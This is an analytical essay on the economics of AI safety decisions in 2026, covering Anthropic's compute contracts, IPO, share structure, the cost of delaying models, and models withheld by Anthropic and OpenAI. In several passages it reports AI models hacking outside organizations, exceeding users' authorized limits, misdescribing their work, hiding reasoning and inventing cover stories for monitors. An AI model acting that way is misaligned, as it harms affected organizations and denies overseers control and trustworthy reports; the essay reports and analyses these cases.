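Google and SpaceX can pay for AI with money from their other businesses. Google's parent, Alphabet, made a profit of about $132 billion in 2025, largely from advertising. SpaceX, which bought Musk's xAI in February 2026, sells rocket launches and satellite internet access. It also raised $85.7 billion by listing its shares in June, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range*. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Google still planned to raise $80 billion in outside money for its AI expansion.

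Google or SpaceX could fund an AI laboratory for years without a successful model, while a developer that sells only AI would have to persuade investors to keep funding it. This should make it easier for Google and SpaceX to delay a release, but there is little sign that it has made them more careful. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's experts gave Google DeepMind the same overall grade as OpenAI, and gave xAI an F.

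Google and SpaceX also earn money by renting computers to Anthropic. If Anthropic delayed a model, some of its customers might switch to Google's Gemini, and Google would still collect its cloud fees from Anthropic. But Google also owns Anthropic shares, so it would not gain from a delay that did Anthropic lasting damage.

### How much compute Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic has signed contracts with several suppliers, including these:

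| Supplier | Commitment | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About $121.3 billion | To 2033 |
| SpaceX's AI business | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | To 2033 and 2034 |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | – |

The SpaceX contracts require by far the highest payments. Anthropic expected to owe about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which it thought would happen in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

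Published totals for all of Anthropic's commitments range from $518 billion to about $900 billion, mainly because they count different things. In September, Reuters reported from a draft prospectus that Anthropic would spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over ten years. Anthropic could not cancel about 80% of that or would have to pay it regardless of use, according to 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, a Bulgarian report based on Reuters. Kahawatungu added up the contracts with seven named suppliers in the October filing and got about $637 billion.

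The largest totals cover all purchase commitments and leases, including some that Anthropic signed after September 30. On November 10 this total was $900.9 billion. Much of the spending after the first year continues until 2045, so the total is not directly comparable with a ten-year estimate, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) notes. Anthropic also kept signing deals, and its commitment to Google alone rose by $6.8 billion in the week between the October filing and the first amendment.

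Only part of the $900.9 billion is due soon. Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, or about $5.9 billion a month, slightly more than its average monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026. It expects to spend $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range At $70-$78 Per Share; Launches Roadshow* (2026). After the first year, the average is about $117 billion a year. Anthropic's run-rate revenue at the end of October was about $81 billion, so it signed these contracts expecting to grow much more.

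Some of Anthropic's financing also depends on growth. Google can make $30 billion of its funding conditional on revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If a delayed release caused Anthropic to miss such a target, it could lose funding worth many times the missed sales. The Broadcom notes in Rijo's title let Anthropic pay rent on chips with debt instead of cash. Interest accumulates at 9%, a rate that doubles a debt in about eight years. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that slower growth than expected could raise the risk of defaulting under its financing agreements.

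Anthropic could still miss a month or two of growth without going out of business. At the end of September it had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, and it expected to receive another $84.6 billion from selling shares. Together these would cover the first year's payments about three times over, even if it had no revenue.

### What a month's delay might cost

The accounts allow a rough estimate of how much Anthropic would lose by holding back its new models for a month. Its revenue averaged $5.65 billion a month in the third quarter, up 47% from the second quarter, which is equivalent to compound growth of about 13.6% a month.

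Suppose that all of this growth came from new models. If Anthropic released nothing new for a month, its revenue would stay at $5.65 billion when it would otherwise have risen by 13.6%. It would lose:

$5.65 billion × 0.136 ≈ $0.8 billion

The total cost of the delay depends on how long the gap lasts. If customers bought the new model as soon as it came out and revenue immediately returned to its earlier path, Anthropic would lose only the $0.8 billion. If revenue stayed a month behind that path for a year, Anthropic would lose more than $9 billion, even if the gap never widened.

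Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose by $10 billion in October, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. Dividing by 12 to get a monthly amount again gives about $0.8 billion.

The estimate probably overstates the sales lost in the first month. Some growth comes from existing customers who find more uses for models they already have, and from new customers who would have signed up anyway. Anthropic is also short of compute, so it can sell all its capacity using older models, and a new model adds revenue only if customers will pay more for the same amount of computing.

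Anthropic expects to owe SpaceX $3.1 billion a month, about four times the estimated loss. It owes this money with or without the delay, so the bill is not part of the delay's cost. But the bill makes lost revenue harder to absorb, because Anthropic cannot cut its spending to match.

The calculation leaves out several effects that could make a delay much more expensive. Customers who switched to a rival during the month might not come back. The share price might also fall, and at a valuation of $1 trillion, a 1% fall would cost shareholders $10 billion, though it would not reduce the company's cash. Anthropic uses its best models for its own research, so a delay that also kept a new model from its staff would slow the development of later models. A delay could also save money if it let Anthropic find a fault before customers did.

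Anthropic's third-quarter results suggest that falling behind competitors can matter more than a one-month delay. Its revenue grew 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026, but only 47% between the second and third. Thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to models that people disliked and a strong new model from OpenAI. Seasonal demand may also have contributed, and growth of 144% a quarter could not have lasted long. Still, the slowdown is consistent with customers moving quickly to whichever model is best.

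A company that thinks in these terms would worry less about the $0.8 billion than about a rival launching during the month. If all its rivals waited too, most of the permanent loss of customers would disappear, and what remained would be small compared with Anthropic's cash.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in the original filing dealt with risks. Many of these risks concern ordinary matters such as chip supply. Others involve conflicts between safety and revenue that developers rarely describe so plainly.

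Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety work were uncertain, and that staying at the frontier meant frequent releases. It also warned that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* This warning gives Anthropic some legal room to delay a model, since shareholders can't easily complain about a risk it disclosed before they bought shares.

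The sharpest conflict is over AI that speeds up AI research. Thezvi reads this as Anthropic's core business plan and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. But CBS News reports that Anthropic also acknowledged that new models might then arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Its models already write much of its code and carry out a growing share of its research, including safety research. If one of them were misaligned, it could undermine that work or introduce flaws into its successors. Anthropic added that models were getting better at hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

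In the amendment of November 2, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress, a threshold it had raised in February and narrowed in July. Three days later, McCandlish promised a report on the subject under the policy. Securities law makes a company liable for leaving out important facts, and it seems to have brought the information out sooner than Anthropic's own safety framework did.

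Anthropic also warned that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. The judgment-proof problem that Shavell described therefore applies even to a trillion-dollar company.

Readers disagree about how candid the prospectus is. Thezvi thinks that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety because it wants to look like a normal company. David Hsu, who teaches at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capabilities could outpace safety. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Anthropic included the admissions but worded most of them as possibilities.

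Despite the warnings, investors had placed enough orders to cover all the shares on offer by about a week before trading began, according to people who spoke to CNBC.

### The price and the buyers

Anthropic and its founders offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise up to $64.4 billion. At $78 a share, the company would be worth about $1.02 trillion based on the shares that would exist after the sale, or about $1.4 trillion including stock options and other rights to future shares. Both figures are below the $2 trillion that some investors had been discussing earlier in the fall.

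Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting shares. Several of them also sell Anthropic chips or computing power, so some of the money will return to them as payment, as it did when Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. These suppliers gain if Anthropic spends more on compute, and a long pause in development would hurt them as both shareholders and suppliers.

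### Who controls Anthropic after the listing

Most of the company's new owners have very little say in what it does. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven founders (a single share) | 50.1% of the total on ordinary matters | No |
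| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

Any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote their special share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Dario Amodei therefore needs three of his co-founders to agree with him to outvote the other shareholders. If no majority agrees, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share keeps 50.1% of the vote however many new shares Anthropic issues, and the founders keep it however many of their other shares they give away.

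The trust can elect and remove most of the directors, but neither it nor its trustees can run the company day to day or set its strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself and would have to choose directors willing to do so.

If the directors chosen by the trust wanted to hold back a model that Amodei wanted to release, they could order a delay by voting together and, as a last resort, could replace him. The founders could not remove those directors with their own share, which counts only in elections for the other seats. The founders could overrule the trust only with the support of employees, through the Class E shares. Thezvi reports that employees get these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Public shareholders could object or sell their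 shares, but could not decide whether the model was released.

If the founders instead wanted to delay a model that investors wanted on sale, the investors would lose any vote. The directors would also have a legal basis for siding with the founders, because the company is a public benefit corporation. The structure therefore protects cautious founders very well from impatient shareholders. When the founders themselves are impatient, it protects the public only if the trust picks directors who will stand up to them.

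There are reasons to doubt that it has. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust was entitled to choose four of the seven directors in early October 2026, but one of its seats was vacant. The board therefore had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Amodei entitled to break ties. The trust would not have a majority until it filled the vacant seat.

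The trustees have little background in AI safety. At the time of the filing they were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a fifth seat was vacant. Thezvi calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees could hire experts, but they would have to know when to ask for advice and have enough information to question management's claims, which OpenAI's board had trouble doing in 2023.

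The rule that trustees have no financial stake does not extend to the directors they choose. A charitable fund set up by Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and Anthropic's lead independent director, said it might buy up to $300 million of shares in the offering, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The article also mentions a proposed $3 million purchase by Chris Liddell, one of two members of the board's safety and risk committee. Directors of most companies own shares, and investors usually like them to, but a safety committee member who owns shares may lose money by recommending a delay.

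When Anthropic's directors decide safety questions, they can also consider shareholders' financial interests, and no formula sets how much weight those interests get. OpenAI's agreement with California requires its directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety questions.

The founders' control will eventually end. If fewer than three of them remain in the founders' company for 90 days in a row, Anthropic takes back the special share without payment after a further 450 days, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The employees' special votes end at the same time. The trust would still elect most of the directors, and nobody could overrule it in the same way. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower.

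Investors who cannot outvote Anthropic's founders can still influence the company by refusing to fund it. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of bills to pay and may need to sell more shares or borrow more. It told investors that it might have to raise money "sooner than expected". If the founders expect to raise money again, they have a reason to keep investors satisfied, even though nobody can dismiss them for failing to do so.

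### Founders' and employees' wealth

Each of the seven founders held about 240 million shares before the listing and planned to sell 3,378,378 of them. At $74, the middle of the price range, those sales would bring each founder $250 million. Amodei's remaining stake would be worth about $17.6 billion.

All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. If Amodei does so, he will keep about $3.5 billion at that price, and a 10% fall in the shares would cost him some $350 million instead of $1.8 billion. The pledge weakens his financial interest in a quick release, but how much depends on how he values the money he gives away. A founder who cared as much about his charities as about himself would want a high share price as much as before.

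Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund also owns about 5% of the company. Its 846.8 million Class N shares would be worth about $63 billion at $74 each. The fund has no votes, so it cannot push for higher profits directly, but like the OpenAI Foundation, it will have more to spend on good causes if the company does well.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, and many of them also have a lot at stake because they hold shares or options. The listing gives their holdings a daily market price, so they can see how much a delay or a scandal costs them. But it also makes leaving easier, because they can sell shares on an exchange without the company's permission. OpenAI's exit agreements were so effective partly because the company could exclude former employees from its private share sales.

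Some of Anthropic's critics think that no voting structure or pledge would make its work acceptable. In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside its San Francisco offices to demand that it stop racing to build AGI. Other protesters fasted outside Google DeepMind in London, where Michaël Trazzi asked Hassabis to commit to a halt if the other major developers agreed to one. The protests drew press attention, but neither company changed its plans. Such protests have little effect on a developer unless they persuade customers, staff or politicians.

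OpenAI is preparing to follow Anthropic onto the stock market. Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told associates the company was aiming to list in 2027. It will probably have to convince investors that its losses will shrink, and they can now compare it with Anthropic, which has come close to breaking even. That gives OpenAI a reason to show growth in the months before the sale, when an alarming incident would also be unusually expensive. Once OpenAI files, it will have to publish its accounts and compute contracts, and outsiders could then work out what a month's delay costs OpenAI too.

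## Models withheld, delayed or restricted in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models or put sales at risk, citing safety. They often gave up less revenue than it seemed, because both kept selling other models.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

The first such decision of the year restricted how a customer could use a model. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Defense Department, but did not allow the department to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. Amodei refused. He supported most military uses, but argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

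That day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

The government was a small customer. If Anthropic had received the whole $200 million in the first half of 2026, it would have been about 1.2% of the company's revenue for those months. The designation threatened far more, because Hegseth said that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have applied to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supplied Anthropic's compute. Anthropic sued, and its finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. He had a reason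 to stress the damage, since the company was asking for urgent relief.

On March 26 Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, in an opinion that thezvi called "scathing" in *AI #162*. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law. Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled between the first and second quarters, so the dispute probably cost it much less than Rao had feared.

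Anthropic's leaders could not have known that in February, and Hegseth had threatened the designation before the deadline, so the refusal is good evidence that they would risk a lot of money to keep a commitment. But that same week, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were not ready. Keeping the limits on military use put sales at risk but did not slow development of its next model. A pause would have let competitors catch up, and the company may be less willing to accept that than to lose a customer.

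### The Mythos models

Anthropic had a more capable model, Mythos, by February, and its existence leaked in March. On April 7 the company announced that it would give an early version, Mythos Preview, only to selected partners, through a program called Project Glasswing. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare before such abilities spread.

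According to Carvão's *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (2026), Anthropic gave the program $100 million in credits for using the model. That was less than 1% of its second-quarter revenue. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic could also earn money from the restricted model. Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview* lists prices of $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent by a customer and $125 per million written by the model. According to the same source, 12 founding organizations and about 40 operators of critical infrastructure had access.

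On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and offered Mythos 5 only to approved organizations. According to mythos.one, the two use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 passes risky requests about hacking or biology to an older model, Opus 4.8.

According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The loss of immediate sales was probably modest. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 while Mythos was restricted, and its revenue grew much faster in the second quarter than in the third. Anthropic was also short of compute, and Mythos Preview seems to have been expensive to run, since partners paid 2.5 times as much per token for it as Anthropic later charged for Fable 5.1. The company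 therefore could not have served many more customers without taking chips away from other models.

Anthropic chose partners who could repair widely used software, and it added special restrictions on hacking and biology when it released Fable 5. Those choices fit the stated reason better than a chip shortage, which could explain a high price or a waiting list but neither of them.

### The government's export restrictions

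Later in June the US government imposed export restrictions that barred Anthropic from supplying Mythos to foreigners. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, writes that the government's action took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, and that the government then restricted access to OpenAI's as well.

In June the government set the limits and Anthropic lost sales it wanted to make, so the episode provides no evidence about the company's willingness to give up money. In the Defense Department dispute, by contrast, the government punished Anthropic for refusing to relax limits that the company had set itself.

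Developers have a financial reason to fear regulators. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $127 million a day in the second quarter. If we assume, for illustration, that its best models brought in a quarter of that, losing them for twenty days would have cost it roughly $635 million, less whatever customers spent on older models instead. A developer that expects the government to act after a scandal can save money by holding back a dangerous model first.

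### Opus 5.5 and the call to slow down

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed break-ins by their own models. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked the three organizations listed in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

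Anthropic also temporarily changed its pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called this a good first step, but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". He also thought companies were still not using the extra time to build serious preventive controls.

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a departing Anthropic researcher, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". On September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later.

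The release did not strictly contradict the essay, because Anthropic had already trained the model, and selling it does not by itself make the next one more capable. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes the same distinction, treating longer holds before release as separate from slowing development. But sales of Opus 5.5 helped pay for further training, and a strong new product gives competitors a reason to hurry. Anthropic estimated in its safety report on Opus 5.5 that its progress was at least 1.5 times as fast as before, according to thezvi. Amodei was asking for a slowdown that would bind everyone, and without one, his company behaved much like its competitors.

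Altman supported the call the same day. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that he also said OpenAI would postpone its stock market listing until 2027 because of safety concerns. A private company has fewer shareholders to satisfy each quarter, so the delay could make caution easier. However, OpenAI's finance chief had reportedly mentioned 2027 as the target almost a year earlier, and OpenAI had closed a $122 billion funding round in the spring, so it could afford to wait. The delay also gave it more time to reduce its losses before investors saw its accounts.

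### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its leading model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of what users had authorized, or for how it described the work it had done. Jain said there was a trade-off between keeping an agent within those limits and avoiding "laziness", where the agent gives up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

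The cancellation came at an awkward time because OpenAI was due to hold its annual developer conference the next day. Launching the model would also have been awkward, because on the same Monday OpenAI apologized for responding slowly after its agents accessed Australian government websites without permission, and Britain's AI Security Institute published a study of OpenAI's existing model, GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra spontaneously carried out cyberattacks significantly more often than two predecessors, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). President Trump and the Speaker of the House were to meet executives from OpenAI and other AI companies on Tuesday.

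OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November (thezvi, *AI #196*), so customers waited at most about two months for an upgrade. OpenAI was taking in about $3.3 billion a month. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised that by 5% (an invented figure), cancelling it cost about $330 million over two months. That is small compared with OpenAI's losses, and the company kept earning money from GPT-6 Astra.

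The cancellation shows that a failed test can stop a launch at OpenAI, even at an inconvenient time. That contrasts with reports that the company hurried its tests of GPT-4o in 2024. But paying customers would have noticed the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. A business that asks an agent to tidy up a database does not want it to change other systems and then give a misleading account of what it did. OpenAI might well have held the model back even if it cared only about sales.

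### Anthropic's November measures

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. On November 30, eleven days after trading began, Amodei announced three measures:

- Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.
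- For 14 days after training a model that advanced the frontier, it would not use that model for research to make later models more capable. Safety and security research could go ahead.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay. Anthropic would use the time to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect its models from theft, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He called the six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, and said Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

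Two estimates suggest that the effect on progress will be small. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model, so the estimates are not independent.

| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
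|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all office work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days |

The first three figures are medians, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. The training delay achieves so little because Anthropic's other research continues. When pretraining starts in January, the company can use any better methods it has found in the meantime.

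The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new frontier model. If Anthropic built four such models in a row, the waits would add up to 56 days. The actual delay would be shorter because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which Gould and Bostock point out is only slightly worse. The estimates in the table also assume that Anthropic keeps the rule throughout AI's rapid speedup of its own development, when waiting would be most expensive. Anthropic has so far promised the wait only as an experiment.

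Tech Trenches also objects that outsiders never saw the original training schedule and will not see when the run starts. Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect it from theft. The disclosure makes it more likely that the delay is real, since a false statement in a prospectus can bring lawsuits. It also means that the most prominent of the November measures was not entirely new.

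The training delay has no obvious cost to Anthropic, though Amodei wrote of "costly delays". It does not affect sales until the finished model would have gone on sale, and Anthropic can use the chips for other work until January. The pause on general release could cost more, depending on how long it lasts and whether a competitor launches in the meantime. Anthropic's most recent models had been on sale for only three weeks.

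Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement, adding roughly $190 billion to the company's value. Some of the rise was unrelated to the announcement. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares.

### Models that companies keep for themselves

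Six days before the announcement, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in some tests, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or invented a cover story to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others want companies to stop training new models.

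The sources were anonymous and Mills does not say how many employees share their view, so the report does not show that most do. But it covers two competing companies, and neither denied that its internal models were hard to make safe. OpenAI said it had new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", but also that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

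Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and several told Mills that they feared executives would choose profit over safety. Internal use does not remove that conflict, because a company can earn money from a model that it never sells:

- It can use the model for research. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).
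- It can sell the model's work. Mills describes a proposal to offer products for business, science and mathematics without giving customers the model itself.
- It can use the model's achievements to attract customers, staff and investors. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years.
- It can make imitation harder. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods.

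A company that keeps its best model internal still gives up sales, and ChinaTalk expects American developers to lose revenue if they hold models back for longer. But using the model for research could bring the next public model forward. At Anthropic's recent rate of growth, gaining a month would be worth about $0.8 billion, by the same rough calculation that gave the cost of a month's delay. That gain can offset some or even all of the lost sales.

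Withholding a model can also leave the public less safe than it appears. Unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in and some of the year's other serious incidents. If a model never goes on sale, outside researchers and customers are unlikely to find its faults, and a rule that applies only to releases would not cover it.

### Weighing the explanations

The fact that unreliable agents are bad products explains OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra better than it explains any other case. It does not explain Mythos well, because Anthropic restricted that model for being too good at finding security flaws, an ability that many customers would have paid for.

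Fear of lawsuits and regulation could explain both. If criminals had used Mythos to break into banks or hospitals, the victims might have sued Anthropic, and the government might have restricted the model sooner. This fear probably grew after the government showed in June that it would act, and again after companies disclosed break-ins over the summer. But Anthropic antagonized the government in February by refusing its demand, which a company worried mainly about regulators would have been unlikely to do.

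Some people suspected that AI companies were seeking publicity. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, mentions readers who took Amodei's September essay for "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO", although Alberto takes Amodei's concern at face value. The suspicion is fairly plausible for the November announcement, since Anthropic presented as a new safety measure a delay that it had already listed among the risks for investors. It is not very plausible for GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI confirmed that story only after The Wall Street Journal broke it, and a company looking for credit would probably have announced it first.

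Everything Anthropic and OpenAI held back is consistent with real concern for safety, but most of these decisions cost the companies so little money that the concern did not have to be very strong. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced into it. The Defense Department dispute and the restriction of Mythos are the best evidence for Amodei's claim. Even in those cases, Anthropic kept developing stronger models, and a long halt to that development would have cost it the most.

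### Whether customers reward safety

Developers would not have to choose between caution and revenue if customers rewarded safety. The Defense Department dispute was the closest thing to a public test of whether they do. On the weekend after the federal ban, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that, after OpenAI announced its own military agreement, US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in a day.

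These figures show that a stand on principle can win customers quickly. They are weaker evidence that customers reward safety, since people may have been reacting to President Trump, to surveillance or to the news coverage. Anthropic also earns most of its money from businesses, which usually take longer than consumers to choose software. Its business sales grew very fast that spring, but its models were also improving, and nobody has separated the effect of the stand from the effect of better models.

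Amodei's evidence is mainly about recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He says something similar "sometimes" happens with customers. Thezvi points out that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a safety practice influenced them.

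Customers seem to value safety when a failure would hurt them. OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix an agent that exceeded its instructions, as the model of AI markets described earlier would predict. But customers also want agents that persist with difficult tasks, so they reward some of the behavior that makes agents harder to control. ChatGPT users also had conflicting preferences in 2025, when many protested after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model.

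Filters against hacking and biological weapons mostly protect people who are not customers. The safeguards on Fable 5 caused controversy as soon as Anthropic released it, according to thezvi's *AI #172*. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* describes September's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic gives the less restricted version to approved security experts and researchers, because the filters can block legitimate work. The extra protection makes the product less useful to these customers, so Anthropic has to justify it by something other than their willingness to pay.

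## Proposals to bind all developers at once, 2024 to 2026

Developers have often said that being careful alone would put them behind their competitors. A law that bound all of them would largely remove that disadvantage, because customers are less likely to leave a company that delays a model if its rivals have to wait too. In the Armstrong model's worked example, both teams would do better if a rule forced them to take full precautions, so companies in that position should lobby for one.

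However, rules cost money to follow, and a fixed cost is harder on small companies. If audits and reports cost $30 million a year, that would be less than 0.05% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but half the revenue of a startup that takes in $60 million. Lawmakers can exempt the startup, but its models may also be dangerous.

### California's two bills

The first major proposal was SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. The state could have sued developers that did not comply.

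In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to license the most powerful models. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that such rules should be federal. Congress was not close to passing any, so OpenAI gave up nothing by preferring federal rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, saying that a law based on a model's size could miss smaller models that were equally dangerous.

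Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which mainly requires disclosure. TechCrunch reported that Meta and OpenAI had lobbied against it.

| Developer | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Urged Newsom to accept federal or European commitments instead of separate state rules |
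| Google | Opposed it | Did not endorse it; a trade group it helps fund opposed it |
| Meta | Opposed it | Called it a positive step after lobbying against it |
| xAI | Musk supported it | No prominent position |

Under SB 53, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also report serious incidents within 15 days, give the state confidential risk assessments and protect whistleblowers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*.

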